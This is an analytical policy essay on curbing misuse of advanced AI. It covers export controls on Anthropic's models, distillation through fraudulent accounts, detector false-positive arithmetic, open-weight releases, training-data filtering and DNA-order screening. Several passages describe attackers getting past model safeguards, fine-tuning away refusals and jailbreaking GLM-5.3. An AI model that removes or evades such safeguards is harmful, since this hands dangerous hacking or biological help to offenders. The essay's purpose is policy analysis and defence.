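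Anthropic objected that a minor finding was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later tested other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if those tests are right, attackers could get nearly everything the order withheld from other models. Officials may have feared that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one.

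The legal basis was also new. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm Mayer Brown explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

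On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

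Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found, but interfered more often with ordinary programming. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and a share of its computing power for testing and research.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first. This was probably because the government could name organisations it trusted to use Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone. So vetted access made a narrower order possible, at least for one of the models.

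Checking every user's identity would have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually don't prove nationality. Many people also use a model through their employer's software, where the provider knows the company but not the employee, so Anthropic would have had to rely on thousands of customers to check their own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for any internal tool or automated agent that might pass a foreign employee's requests to the models.

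The department based the order partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence services, such as China's and Russia's, would get the models. Those services are the users least likely to give their real nationality, so a nationality rule mainly excludes people who do, such as a Canadian programmer working for an American firm.

For an authority to cut off selected users in an emergency, providers would need to record in advance which organisations use a model and be able to switch off one group without affecting the others. Anthropic had told its users about upcoming identity checks only two days before the order arrived. Without a system for cutting off selected users, it could comply only by shutting everyone out.

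Competitors took advantage of the shutdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a licence that lets anyone download, change and sell it, and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana marketed its Fugu Ultra model as free from export-control risk.

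The order could have affected only the timing and advertising of these releases, which Graylin and Rosenwasser call responses to it, because nobody trains a leading model overnight. GLM-5.2 wasn't a full substitute, since it was about four months behind the best closed models on AISI's narrow hacking tasks. The loss of trust is more serious. A foreign company that lost its main AI tool on a Friday evening has a good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, and no provider will be able to see how the company uses it.

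### What the companies have caught

Providers' own reports are the main public evidence of how people misuse hosted models. In March 2025, Anthropic reported banning someone who used Claude to run political influence campaigns for paying clients. That November, it reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out cyberattacks largely without human involvement. Anthropic later examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

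Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. By then, every type of attacker the company investigated was using the kind of automation it had reported the previous November. Apparent Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Members of a criminal group stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but people misusing those models might have been harder to catch.

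Illegal resale weakens every check based on identity, because the provider knows at most who the reseller is. The NCSC linked such resale to the attacks of autumn 2026. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and another serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of those customers used Claude to write a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

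The largest buyers of such access seem to be AI companies that want to copy a model's abilities by distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

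The September report accuses seven Chinese developers and gives figures for five of them. The daily averages below are totals divided by the number of days in the period, with May to July counted as 92 days.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
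| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it competes with all these companies. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation to a House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had got around its access limits to collect its models' answers. OpenAI is also a competitor, but accusations from two companies with separate records are better evidence than an accusation from one.

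These figures count only what the companies caught. The rise from 16 million exchanges to about 190 million could mean that copying increased, that Anthropic got better at detecting it, or both. The 1.45 million banned accounts can't be used to estimate the number of criminals, because Anthropic also bans people for being under 18 or living in an unsupported country.

A provider could estimate how many offending accounts it misses by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose one method finds 100 offending accounts, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second method found 40% of the accounts that the first one found. If it also found 40% of all offending accounts, there are 200 in total. Together the two methods found 140 of them and missed 60. The estimate will be too low if the same careful offenders tend to evade both methods. Even so, an authority would learn more from it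 than from a count of bans.

Blocking most of the traffic may not prevent copying. If Anthropic had blocked 99.9% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 151,000 would still have got through, far more than the 1,000 examples that were enough in some distillation experiments. Blocking does make a model harder to copy, but it can push a copier to less protected models, through which the ability can still spread. Anthropic observed Z.ai giving up on Fable 5's hacking abilities and turning to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model, because Z.ai's staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

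### Finding a thousand offenders among a billion users

False alarms can overwhelm reviewers even when the detector is much better than the one in the earlier example of a million users. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's billion users are malicious, and its detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 990 malicious users and about a million innocent ones, so roughly one flagged user in a thousand is malicious. At ten minutes per case, reviewing them all would take more than 80 people a year.

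A second check can clear most of the innocent users. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it will flag 980 of the 990 offenders and only about 1,000 of the million innocent users. Nearly half of the people still flagged will be offenders, and reviewing them all will take about 330 hours.

But two checks often make the same mistakes. Both might flag a teacher who writes realistic examples of attacks for a security course. If the second check wrongly flags 10% of the innocent people the first one flagged, 100,000 of them remain flagged, and only one flagged user in a hundred is an offender.

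The provider can also search a smaller group. Suppose a million people use its advanced hacking tools, including 500 of the 1,000 offenders.

| Search | Offenders flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share who are offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, one check | 990 | 999,999 | 0.1% |
| All users, two checks with unrelated mistakes | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |
| All users, two checks with many shared mistakes | 980 | 100,000 | 1% |
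| Users of hacking tools, one check | 495 | 1,000 | 33% |

The narrower search misses the 500 offenders outside the group, so it suits a provider that is mainly worried about hacking. The last row also probably understates how many innocent people the detector would flag, because security professionals do many of the same things as attackers. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would flag about 50,000 innocent people. If the provider had already vetted 900,000 honest professionals and could exclude them, it would flag only about 5,000. Vetting therefore helps find offenders as well as giving defenders better tools.

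False alarms matter less if the response is mild. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets an answer from the less capable Opus 4.8, which may only annoy an innocent programmer. Banning a million innocent people to catch 990 offenders would be intolerable. Asking all the flagged users for identification would be less harsh, but someone would then have to store a million more identity documents.

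### Privacy, foreign users and small firms

Those stored documents are the most obvious risk to privacy. SC Media reports that users have criticised Persona's data retention rules and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Geudens (2026) argues in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* that compulsory identity checks create collections of data that attract thieves, citing the theft of personal data on about 1.2 million people in Flanders from a company that served municipal recycling centres. The theft did not involve AI accounts, but it shows that criminals can obtain data people hand over for a routine purpose.

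Avis adds that identity checks may not be needed to find offenders. In autumn 2026 the security company CrowdStrike traced a man suspected of hacking South Korean financial firms through files, including his AI chats, that he had left open on the internet. An identity register would not have helped much in that case. But investigators are bound to catch careless attackers more often than careful ones, so this case is weak evidence about careful attackers.

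Monitoring requests can reveal more than checking identity documents. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. In those requests, Anthropic's investigators found working passwords for a Russian government database and a request, probably from someone linked to the Chinese army, to analyse surveillance footage of one person. Anthropic considers such discoveries a benefit because providers can warn governments about threats they would otherwise miss. A foreign company might see them as a reason to keep its secrets off American servers. These cases also show that buying from a reseller doesn't protect customers' privacy, since many resellers save and sell their conversations.

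For foreign users, a bigger worry is losing access. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects the best models to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted American companies and a few foreign ones, and to reach everyone else months later. An American government could also use access as leverage in an unrelated trade dispute. The June order made this fear more credible, although Glasswing's expansion to more than 15 countries shows that vetting doesn't have to exclude foreigners. Publishing the selection criteria would help, as would a right of appeal open to foreign organisations.

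Small firms have the least time for applications and the least influence over who gets on a list. Leicht argues that restricting start-ups also holds back innovation, because nobody knows in advance which of them will find the best uses for a new model. Anthropic's verification programme is available only to paying customers. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for people who maintain open-source software. That helps some defenders who can't pay, but a small hospital or water company still needs someone with the time and skill to use the model.

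However, some evidence suggests that safeguards on hosted models reduce the help offenders get. One researcher covertly used Claude, from a country where it isn't offered, for work on making bird flu spread better between mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, which helped mostly with data analysis and planning. Anthropic judged that its better models would have helped far more. The company is assessing its own safeguards here, but its account is plausible, and the possible harm is so great that even a modest reduction in risk would be worth a lot of inconvenience.

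Customer checks also have a commercial purpose. Leicht points out that developers can't recover the cost of a model if competitors copy it within six months, so they will probably demand more identification whatever governments decide. An authority shouldn't assume that checks designed to protect revenue will also catch the most dangerous users, because a terrorist might need only a few hundred requests, far fewer than the millions a copier sends.

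The experience with money laundering is a reason not to check everybody equally. Under a better system, most people could use ordinary models without showing identification. Providers would ask for it when an account showed signs of resale or serious misuse, and would vet people who wanted access to abilities that could cause great harm. They would delete identity documents on a fixed schedule and let people challenge a refusal. They should also relax the strictest checks once anyone can download a model with the same ability.

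## Handling models that anyone can download

Every check on hosted models depends on a provider that stands between the user and the model, and a published model has no such provider. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put the weights of its flagship model on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them and run the model independently. Moonshot cannot recall those copies, log what people ask them or close a user's account. Forkast reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, is 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one external hard drive. A copy can run on machines with no internet connection.

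Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, and a little more training can undo this. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that it takes dozens of training examples and a matter of minutes. Many people don't need to do it themselves, because Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of versions on Hugging Face with every safeguard already removed. Kimi K3.1 Pro had little to remove. It refused none of AISI's hacking tests, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

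### Who can still act

| Point of action | Who can act | What they can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer and outside testers | Remove dangerous training data, test the worst case, release in stages or keep the weights private | Depends on the developer's consent or on a law that binds it |
| Distribution | Sites such as Hugging Face | Refuse a model, stop downloads, look for altered copies | Earlier copies stay in circulation |
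| Hosting for others | Cloud companies and firms that run open models for customers | Identify customers, filter requests, close accounts | Misses anyone with suitable machines |
| Point of harm | DNA suppliers, system owners, police | Refuse orders, repair flaws, investigate | Differs for each kind of harm |

AISI's researchers consider it especially important to remove dangerous training data and run full-access audits before a model is released. In a full-access audit, testers get the weights and retrain the model to be as harmful as possible, since someone else may do so after release. Testing only the version trained to refuse harmful requests would mostly measure safeguards that users can remove.

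A developer can also release a model in stages, offering it first as a hosted service and publishing the weights once it has seen how people misuse it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also argues against treating "open" and "closed" as the only two choices. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available as a hosted model for 12 days before its weights came out. AISI published its hacking results 46 days after the hosted launch, when the weights had been public for nearly five weeks. For outside testers to influence the decision to publish weights, the hosted stage has to last at least as long as their tests.

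Once a model's weights are public, a distribution site can still slow their spread by stopping downloads, and the developer can offer a safer replacement so that fewer people look for the old version. Researchers are also developing ways to trace a model's ancestry from its weights, which would help a site recognise a banned model under a new name. AISI compares this to fingerprinting, which helps investigators even though some offenders evade it.

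Hosting firms are important for monitoring the strongest open-weight models because those models are enormous. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 needs at least 18 of them to load. MIRI's proposed agreement would let no one keep more than 16 outside a monitored site. Eighteen would cost about $560,000 to buy at 2025 prices, or $54 an hour to rent, assuming $3 per chip. Slower, cheaper machines can also run such a model, but with long waits for each answer. Most people who want the full model at a useful speed will therefore pay a company to run it or rent chips from one, and that company can check its customers much as Anthropic or OpenAI does. A law could require these checks for any open-weight model that a fixed test shows to have dangerous abilities. The law would work until a much smaller model could do the same things.

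### Removing dangerous material from training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place, where a later user could unlock it. Removing dangerous material from the training data is meant to keep the model from learning it at all.

The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied what they removed from that text. They targeted biology that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

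The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a list drawn from about 24,000 biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained few enough of these terms to pass without further review. A small classifier then read the rest and let through those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

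The researchers used a public multiple-choice test to measure what the models had learned. Because they found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, they removed questions that other models could guess without seeing the question, and made a harder version in which the model could not compare the possible answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

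The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Those safeguards also failed when the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, but the filtering still worked. Companies often retrain open-weight models for harmless purposes, so they could disable a safeguard without noticing.

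Ten thousand steps still adds little financial protection, because each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, or around $100 at the rental price assumed above. O'Brien and colleagues think the text is harder to get than the computing time, since the dataset they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone who can assemble expert material on a real weapon also has less need for a model to explain it.

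The filtered models could still use dangerous facts that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool. Adding another safeguard reduced this, but no combination the researchers tested withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied information. The models were also far weaker than today's leading models. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, and experiments at this scale cannot rule that out.

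### What Moonshot's cuts achieved

Moonshot applied the idea to hacking in a model near the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as its training progressed. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

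Moonshot then ran an in-house test with recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model had three attempts to produce an attack that could run any code the attacker chose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

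The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed in three attempts, from 9.5% to 19%. But the rest of the new training had improved hacking so much that the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3. The effect may be even smaller against an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would succeed about 43% of the time on each attempt and 94% of the time within five, compared with 90.5% within three for the uncut version. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this.

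AISI's test on simulated networks also suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept much of its ability. On a small company network, it completed the whole attack in three runs out of ten and Claude Mythos 5 did so in two, too few runs to say which is better. Kimi also completed a harder version once, and Mythos 5 nearly did. Neither completed the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models have. As in AISI's July tests, nobody defended the networks. AISI tested only the released model, so its results don't show what effect Moonshot's cuts had.

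The two sets of results also don't show that data removal works for biology but fails for hacking, because the difference may come from when the data was removed. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes its model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so removing data from the later stages would have left whatever K3 had already learned. There is still good reason to expect hacking to be harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas writing an attack relies heavily on understanding code, which is the main thing customers want from such a model.

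Moonshot's figures come from its own test and describe the model as released, before anyone has trained it further on hacking material. Publishing the comparison was still useful. A regulator could ask every developer of a strong open-weight model for the same two scores, plus a third taken after testers have tried to restore the missing skill.

### Rules in the EU and China

Neither the EU's AI Act nor China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires permission to publish weights. The AI Act spares developers of most free and open-source models some paperwork, but if a model carries systemic risk, its developer has the same duties as the developer of a closed one. Some of these duties fit a published model badly, because the developer learns only of reported incidents and cannot repair copies on other people's machines. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant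 gaps of this kind in the Act and its code of practice, and recommends controlling specific high-risk abilities instead of whole models.

China's filing duty covers companies that offer the public a chatbot built on someone else's open-weight model, but publishing weights does not in itself count as offering a service. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promotes open-source AI, and official guidance published a month later warned that criminals could misuse open models but did not forbid their release. Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so the Chinese government has more direct power over their release than any other government. It could order Moonshot to delay a release, while the US and the EU can only offer incentives to do so.

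### A model published abroad

Truth on the Market explains that American law can do little about a free model from another country. Putting a foreign developer on the Entity List, the main export blacklist, stops American firms from supplying it but doesn't stop an American from downloading its model. Software that anyone can freely obtain generally falls outside the export rules. A ban under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on in 2020 when they blocked parts of the restrictions on TikTok.

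National rules can control companies more effectively than they can control model files. A government can refuse to buy products built on a certain model, forbid domestic cloud firms to host it, or tell power companies not to use it. The United States also has influence over Hugging Face and GitHub, which are American companies, though a developer can use a Chinese site instead. These measures affect honest businesses far more than those who ignore the rules.

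Governments can also restrict a foreign developer's access to the chips and models it needs. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by copying Anthropic's Fable on a large scale, using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. No one can recall a model once it is published, but if the accusation is true, better checks on accounts and chips would have made Kimi K3 harder to build.

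Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that bans on open models are impossible in practice. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of users, so if the United States forbids such releases, another country will eventually make them, and Americans will use foreign models with less oversight. This is a strong argument against a lasting ban by one country, but a weaker one against a delay of a few months at the frontier, where only a handful of companies could release a substitute.

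### The case for openness and the case for delay

A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records or state secrets to a provider. Nobody else can change the model overnight or switch it off, as happened to users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires access to the weights. Interconnects predicts that governments and other institutions will pay for more open models as they realise how much they depend on a few companies.

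Defenders need cheap tools as well. Truth on the Market argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, while small open models running locally could catch fraudulent emails and review security logs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the defensive systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source partly for this reason.

The best reply is that few of these benefits require the strongest hacking ability in the first months after it appears. A model that sorts suspicious emails can be a year old, and a ministry that wants independence can keep the models it already has. But this reply convinces only people who trust the delay to end. A small country that has watched the US government cut off foreign users has reason to suspect that the delay will become permanent.

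The argument for delaying some releases is that a developer cannot fix a problem it finds after publishing the weights, while one that waits three months and finds nothing has lost only three months. During the delay, defenders can use the hosted version to fix weaknesses that the model could be used to attack. Toner considers the usual wait between a closed model and its open equivalent a useful source of friction.

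Critics of delay can answer that holding back one model is pointless if another company has published one just as capable. On Moonshot's own test of writing a single attack, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, higher than the released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so keeping Kimi private would have kept little of that skill from anyone. The case for delay was stronger for carrying out a whole break-in, because AISI describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach its level on the simulated networks.

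Moonshot used a different standard to justify the release. It says it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is more responsible than having no rule, but it makes the wrong comparison, because a criminal who uses a closed model has to get past classifiers and may lose the account. A release should instead be judged by how much more the new model can do than the best one already available for download. A delay is worth imposing when that difference is large on a test of serious harm, and it should have an end date so that it doesn't become a ban.

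### When a dangerous ability runs at home

Delays in releasing models are temporary, and the models needed for a given capability get smaller over time. If small models keep matching the leaders within a year, as Epoch's benchmark scores suggested in 2025, by mid-2027 a gaming computer could run a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5 was in June 2026. Monitoring could then no longer rely on hosting firms either.

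Toner's essay on nonproliferation responds to a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. These measures do little about a published model that runs on a gaming computer. An authority that still insisted on controlling such models would have to search homes for chips and monitor what people download and run on their own machines. That would put many more innocent people under scrutiny, and a determined offender could still keep an old copy on an offline computer.

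The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes similar reasoning much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one mainly through luck. Nuclear bombs, for example, happen to need rare material and large factories. If anyone could have made one in a kitchen, cities might not have survived.

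His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If technology keeps advancing, people may at some point gain an ability that lets a small group cause mass destruction.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it, whatever the punishment.
3. Governments cannot currently watch people closely enough to stop nearly all such attempts, or act together reliably across the world.
4. Devastation would then be extremely likely unless the world changed one of these conditions.

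Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the urn contains such a ball. If it does, he sees little hope of halting all dangerous research or changing everyone's motives, which leaves preventive policing and stronger global government. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings, and officers look at anything suspicious and intervene. He suggests a kitchen-bomb world might need this, but he doesn't propose it as a policy for today.

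A small calculation shows why he imagines something so extreme. Suppose 1,000 people would use such a weapon, and a surveillance system has a 99% chance of stopping each one. About ten would succeed. For a 90% chance that none succeeds, the system would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each person. Surveillance that misses one offender in a hundred would work very well against burglary, but it would almost certainly fail to prevent every attack with a bomb that people could make in a kitchen.

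The most serious objection is that whoever runs such a system could use it for any purpose. A government that can see every private conversation can find its opponents before they organise, and a population under constant watch would struggle to remove it. Bostrom acknowledges the danger and suggests designs in which several independent bodies must consent before anyone sees a recording, and in which officials receive only the facts they need. Such a design could restrain a government that respects the other bodies, but it offers little protection once one faction controls them all.

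Mistakes would also harm innocent people. If software watched a billion home computers and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 each day, police would have 100,000 innocent households to investigate daily. They would search the wrong homes if they hurried, and would miss real alarms as they grew used to false ones.

The system also seems unlikely to work. It would have to cover every country, because offenders could prepare in any state that refused to join. A hostile state would probably exempt its own agents. The governments most important to Bostrom's plan would be among the least likely to accept it, and a treaty might bring them in only by giving them the same powers over their own citizens.

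These objections don't refute Bostrom's conditional argument, because a danger can be real even if its remedy is unbearable. But they do show that the remedy could itself be a catastrophe, so the evidence for a black ball would have to be very strong. A hacking model run at home doesn't look like a black ball, because people can repair software and restore systems. An AI that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would come closer, although the novice would still need materials and a laboratory.

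Toner notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology. She asks those who want only a year or two of delay to say so, because talk of stopping misuse indefinitely sounds to outsiders like a call for such surveillance. Her uranium comparison shows how controls on a fixed ability could gradually lead there while becoming less effective. A government can avoid that outcome by deciding in advance where general monitoring stops. It can reasonably monitor large clusters, hosting firms and distribution sites, but police should need specific evidence and a warrant to inspect a private computer, as they do for a private house.

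## Using the delay to prevent harm

If police need specific evidence before they inspect a private computer, some offenders will eventually run dangerous models that nobody is watching. Toner would use the time before that happens, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to make society harder to hurt. The buffer begins when people can see what criminals will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when that ability is widely available. Much of what defenders can do in that time, such as teaching water companies about new kinds of attack or stockpiling masks, doesn't involve AI.

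### Budgeting the time

An official can plan the buffer like a budget:

time for defence = early warning + lag + delay from new controls − time to recognise the danger

Early warning is the notice an authority gets before a closed model comes out. The lag runs from that release until an open-weight model can do the same things. Measured lags already reflect existing controls, such as the export rules on chips, so only a new control adds time. Some of this time is used up before repairs begin, because few owners will start expensive repairs until someone has tested the model and convinced them that the danger is real.

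Most of these numbers exist for hacking. The White House order of 2 June 2026 lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, and in October Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. AISI published its hacking results for Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 days after the model's hosted launch, which gives a rough idea of how long recognition takes. The example assumes general release comes right after the 30 days.

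| Item | Days |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 30 |
| Lag | 183 to 213 |
| Delay from new controls | 0 |
| Time to recognise the danger | −46 |
| Time for defence | 167 to 197 |

That leaves roughly five and a half to six and a half months, which is probably an overestimate because Epoch measured the lag to October rather than to GLM-5.3's release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, so they were due around 28 August. Measuring to that date instead removes about seven weeks and leaves 118 to 148 days, or four to five months.

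Many organisations are slow to repair their systems. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and that about 8% were still unfixed after a year. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals 59 days after Microsoft had released a fix. These periods are counted from when a fix becomes available. If finding the flaws and writing the fixes takes 60 days first, half of the affected systems will still be vulnerable after 115 days, near the end of a 118-day buffer.

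An authority with so little time has to choose what to protect first, and a regional power company should come before an online shop. Some equipment won't be updated in time, because factories and power stations run control systems for decades and can't easily stop them for an update. Their owners would do better to disconnect those systems from the internet where they can, and to practise running them by hand.

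### Nonproliferation, delay and resilience

People who accept that defenders have limited time still disagree about how hard governments should try to extend it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states altogether. They think all countries, even rivals, have an interest in denying terrorists such models. Their methods come from weapons controls. Governments would track high-end chips as they track uranium, and developers would guard the weights of their most advanced models. AI companies would also build safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens.

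Safeguards prevent harm only as well as those of the least careful developer whose model is strong enough to cause it. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The comparison makes Anthropic, their employer, look good, but an attacker who can download GLM-5.3 has little reason to try to bypass Claude's safeguards.

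Toner could accept all three measures as part of a broader strategy, but she rejects the aim of preventing access indefinitely. She would extend the buffer with modest delays, such as the current wait before open equivalents of frontier models appear, and with better forecasts of what the next models will be able to do. For example, she praises AI companies' trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. In the budget above, a good forecast increases the early warning and reduces the time needed to recognise the danger. Forecasting may also take fewer resources than a new control, since it doesn't depend on stopping smugglers.

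Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of restrictions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and argue that nonproliferation makes society more fragile. A single leak can defeat it, and if only a few companies may offer powerful models, thousands of products will share those models' flaws. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with harm of any kind. They also doubt that a model itself can do much to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the customer is a marketer or a fraudster, whereas an email filter can check the sender and the links.

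Hendrycks and colleagues try to increase the time available, Narayanan and Kapoor try to make adapting faster and less damaging, and Toner would do both. All of them want governments to know more about what advanced AI can do, and none would rely on a model's refusals alone. Hendrycks and colleagues need that knowledge to detect dangerous projects, and Toner needs it for forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself, through measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

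The right mixture depends on the harm. Toner's approach suits hacking well, because a delay of a few months lets defenders fix many flaws, and most victims can restore their systems afterwards. Delay is more valuable against an engineered pandemic, because the harm would be much harder to undo and a society can't prepare for it in four months. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach suits ordinary fraud best, because fraud is common, victims can recover from it, and models good enough to help with it are already widely available.

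Toner agrees with others that defenders could, in some cases, rely on always having the newer model. For instance, they could use one generation of models to defend against hacking by the previous one. But somebody still has to build the defensive product and get it installed. Similarly, a newer model might design a vaccine quickly, but trials and manufacturing would still take months.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

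Sytsma argues that in the long run, governments will achieve more by controlling the inputs needed to turn an AI ability into harm than by controlling the models. These inputs may stay scarce after the models become common. In biology, the main candidate is synthetic DNA. A laboratory sends a supplier the sequence it wants, and the supplier makes and ships the DNA. A supplier that screens its orders uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for it. Staff then examine the doubtful cases and can refuse or report the order.

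Published tests show how much this depends on the supplier. In 2023, MIT researchers sent 38 suppliers test orders that should have raised an alarm, and 36 shipped the material. Suppliers generally had no legal duty to refuse. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported a more encouraging result. Screening software had missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins, but the researchers warned its makers before publishing. This gave the makers a small adaptation buffer, which they used to update the software. It then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

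The United States has since made screening compulsory for some buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays a report in *Science* on a national policy issued on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, so the last should apply by October 2027.

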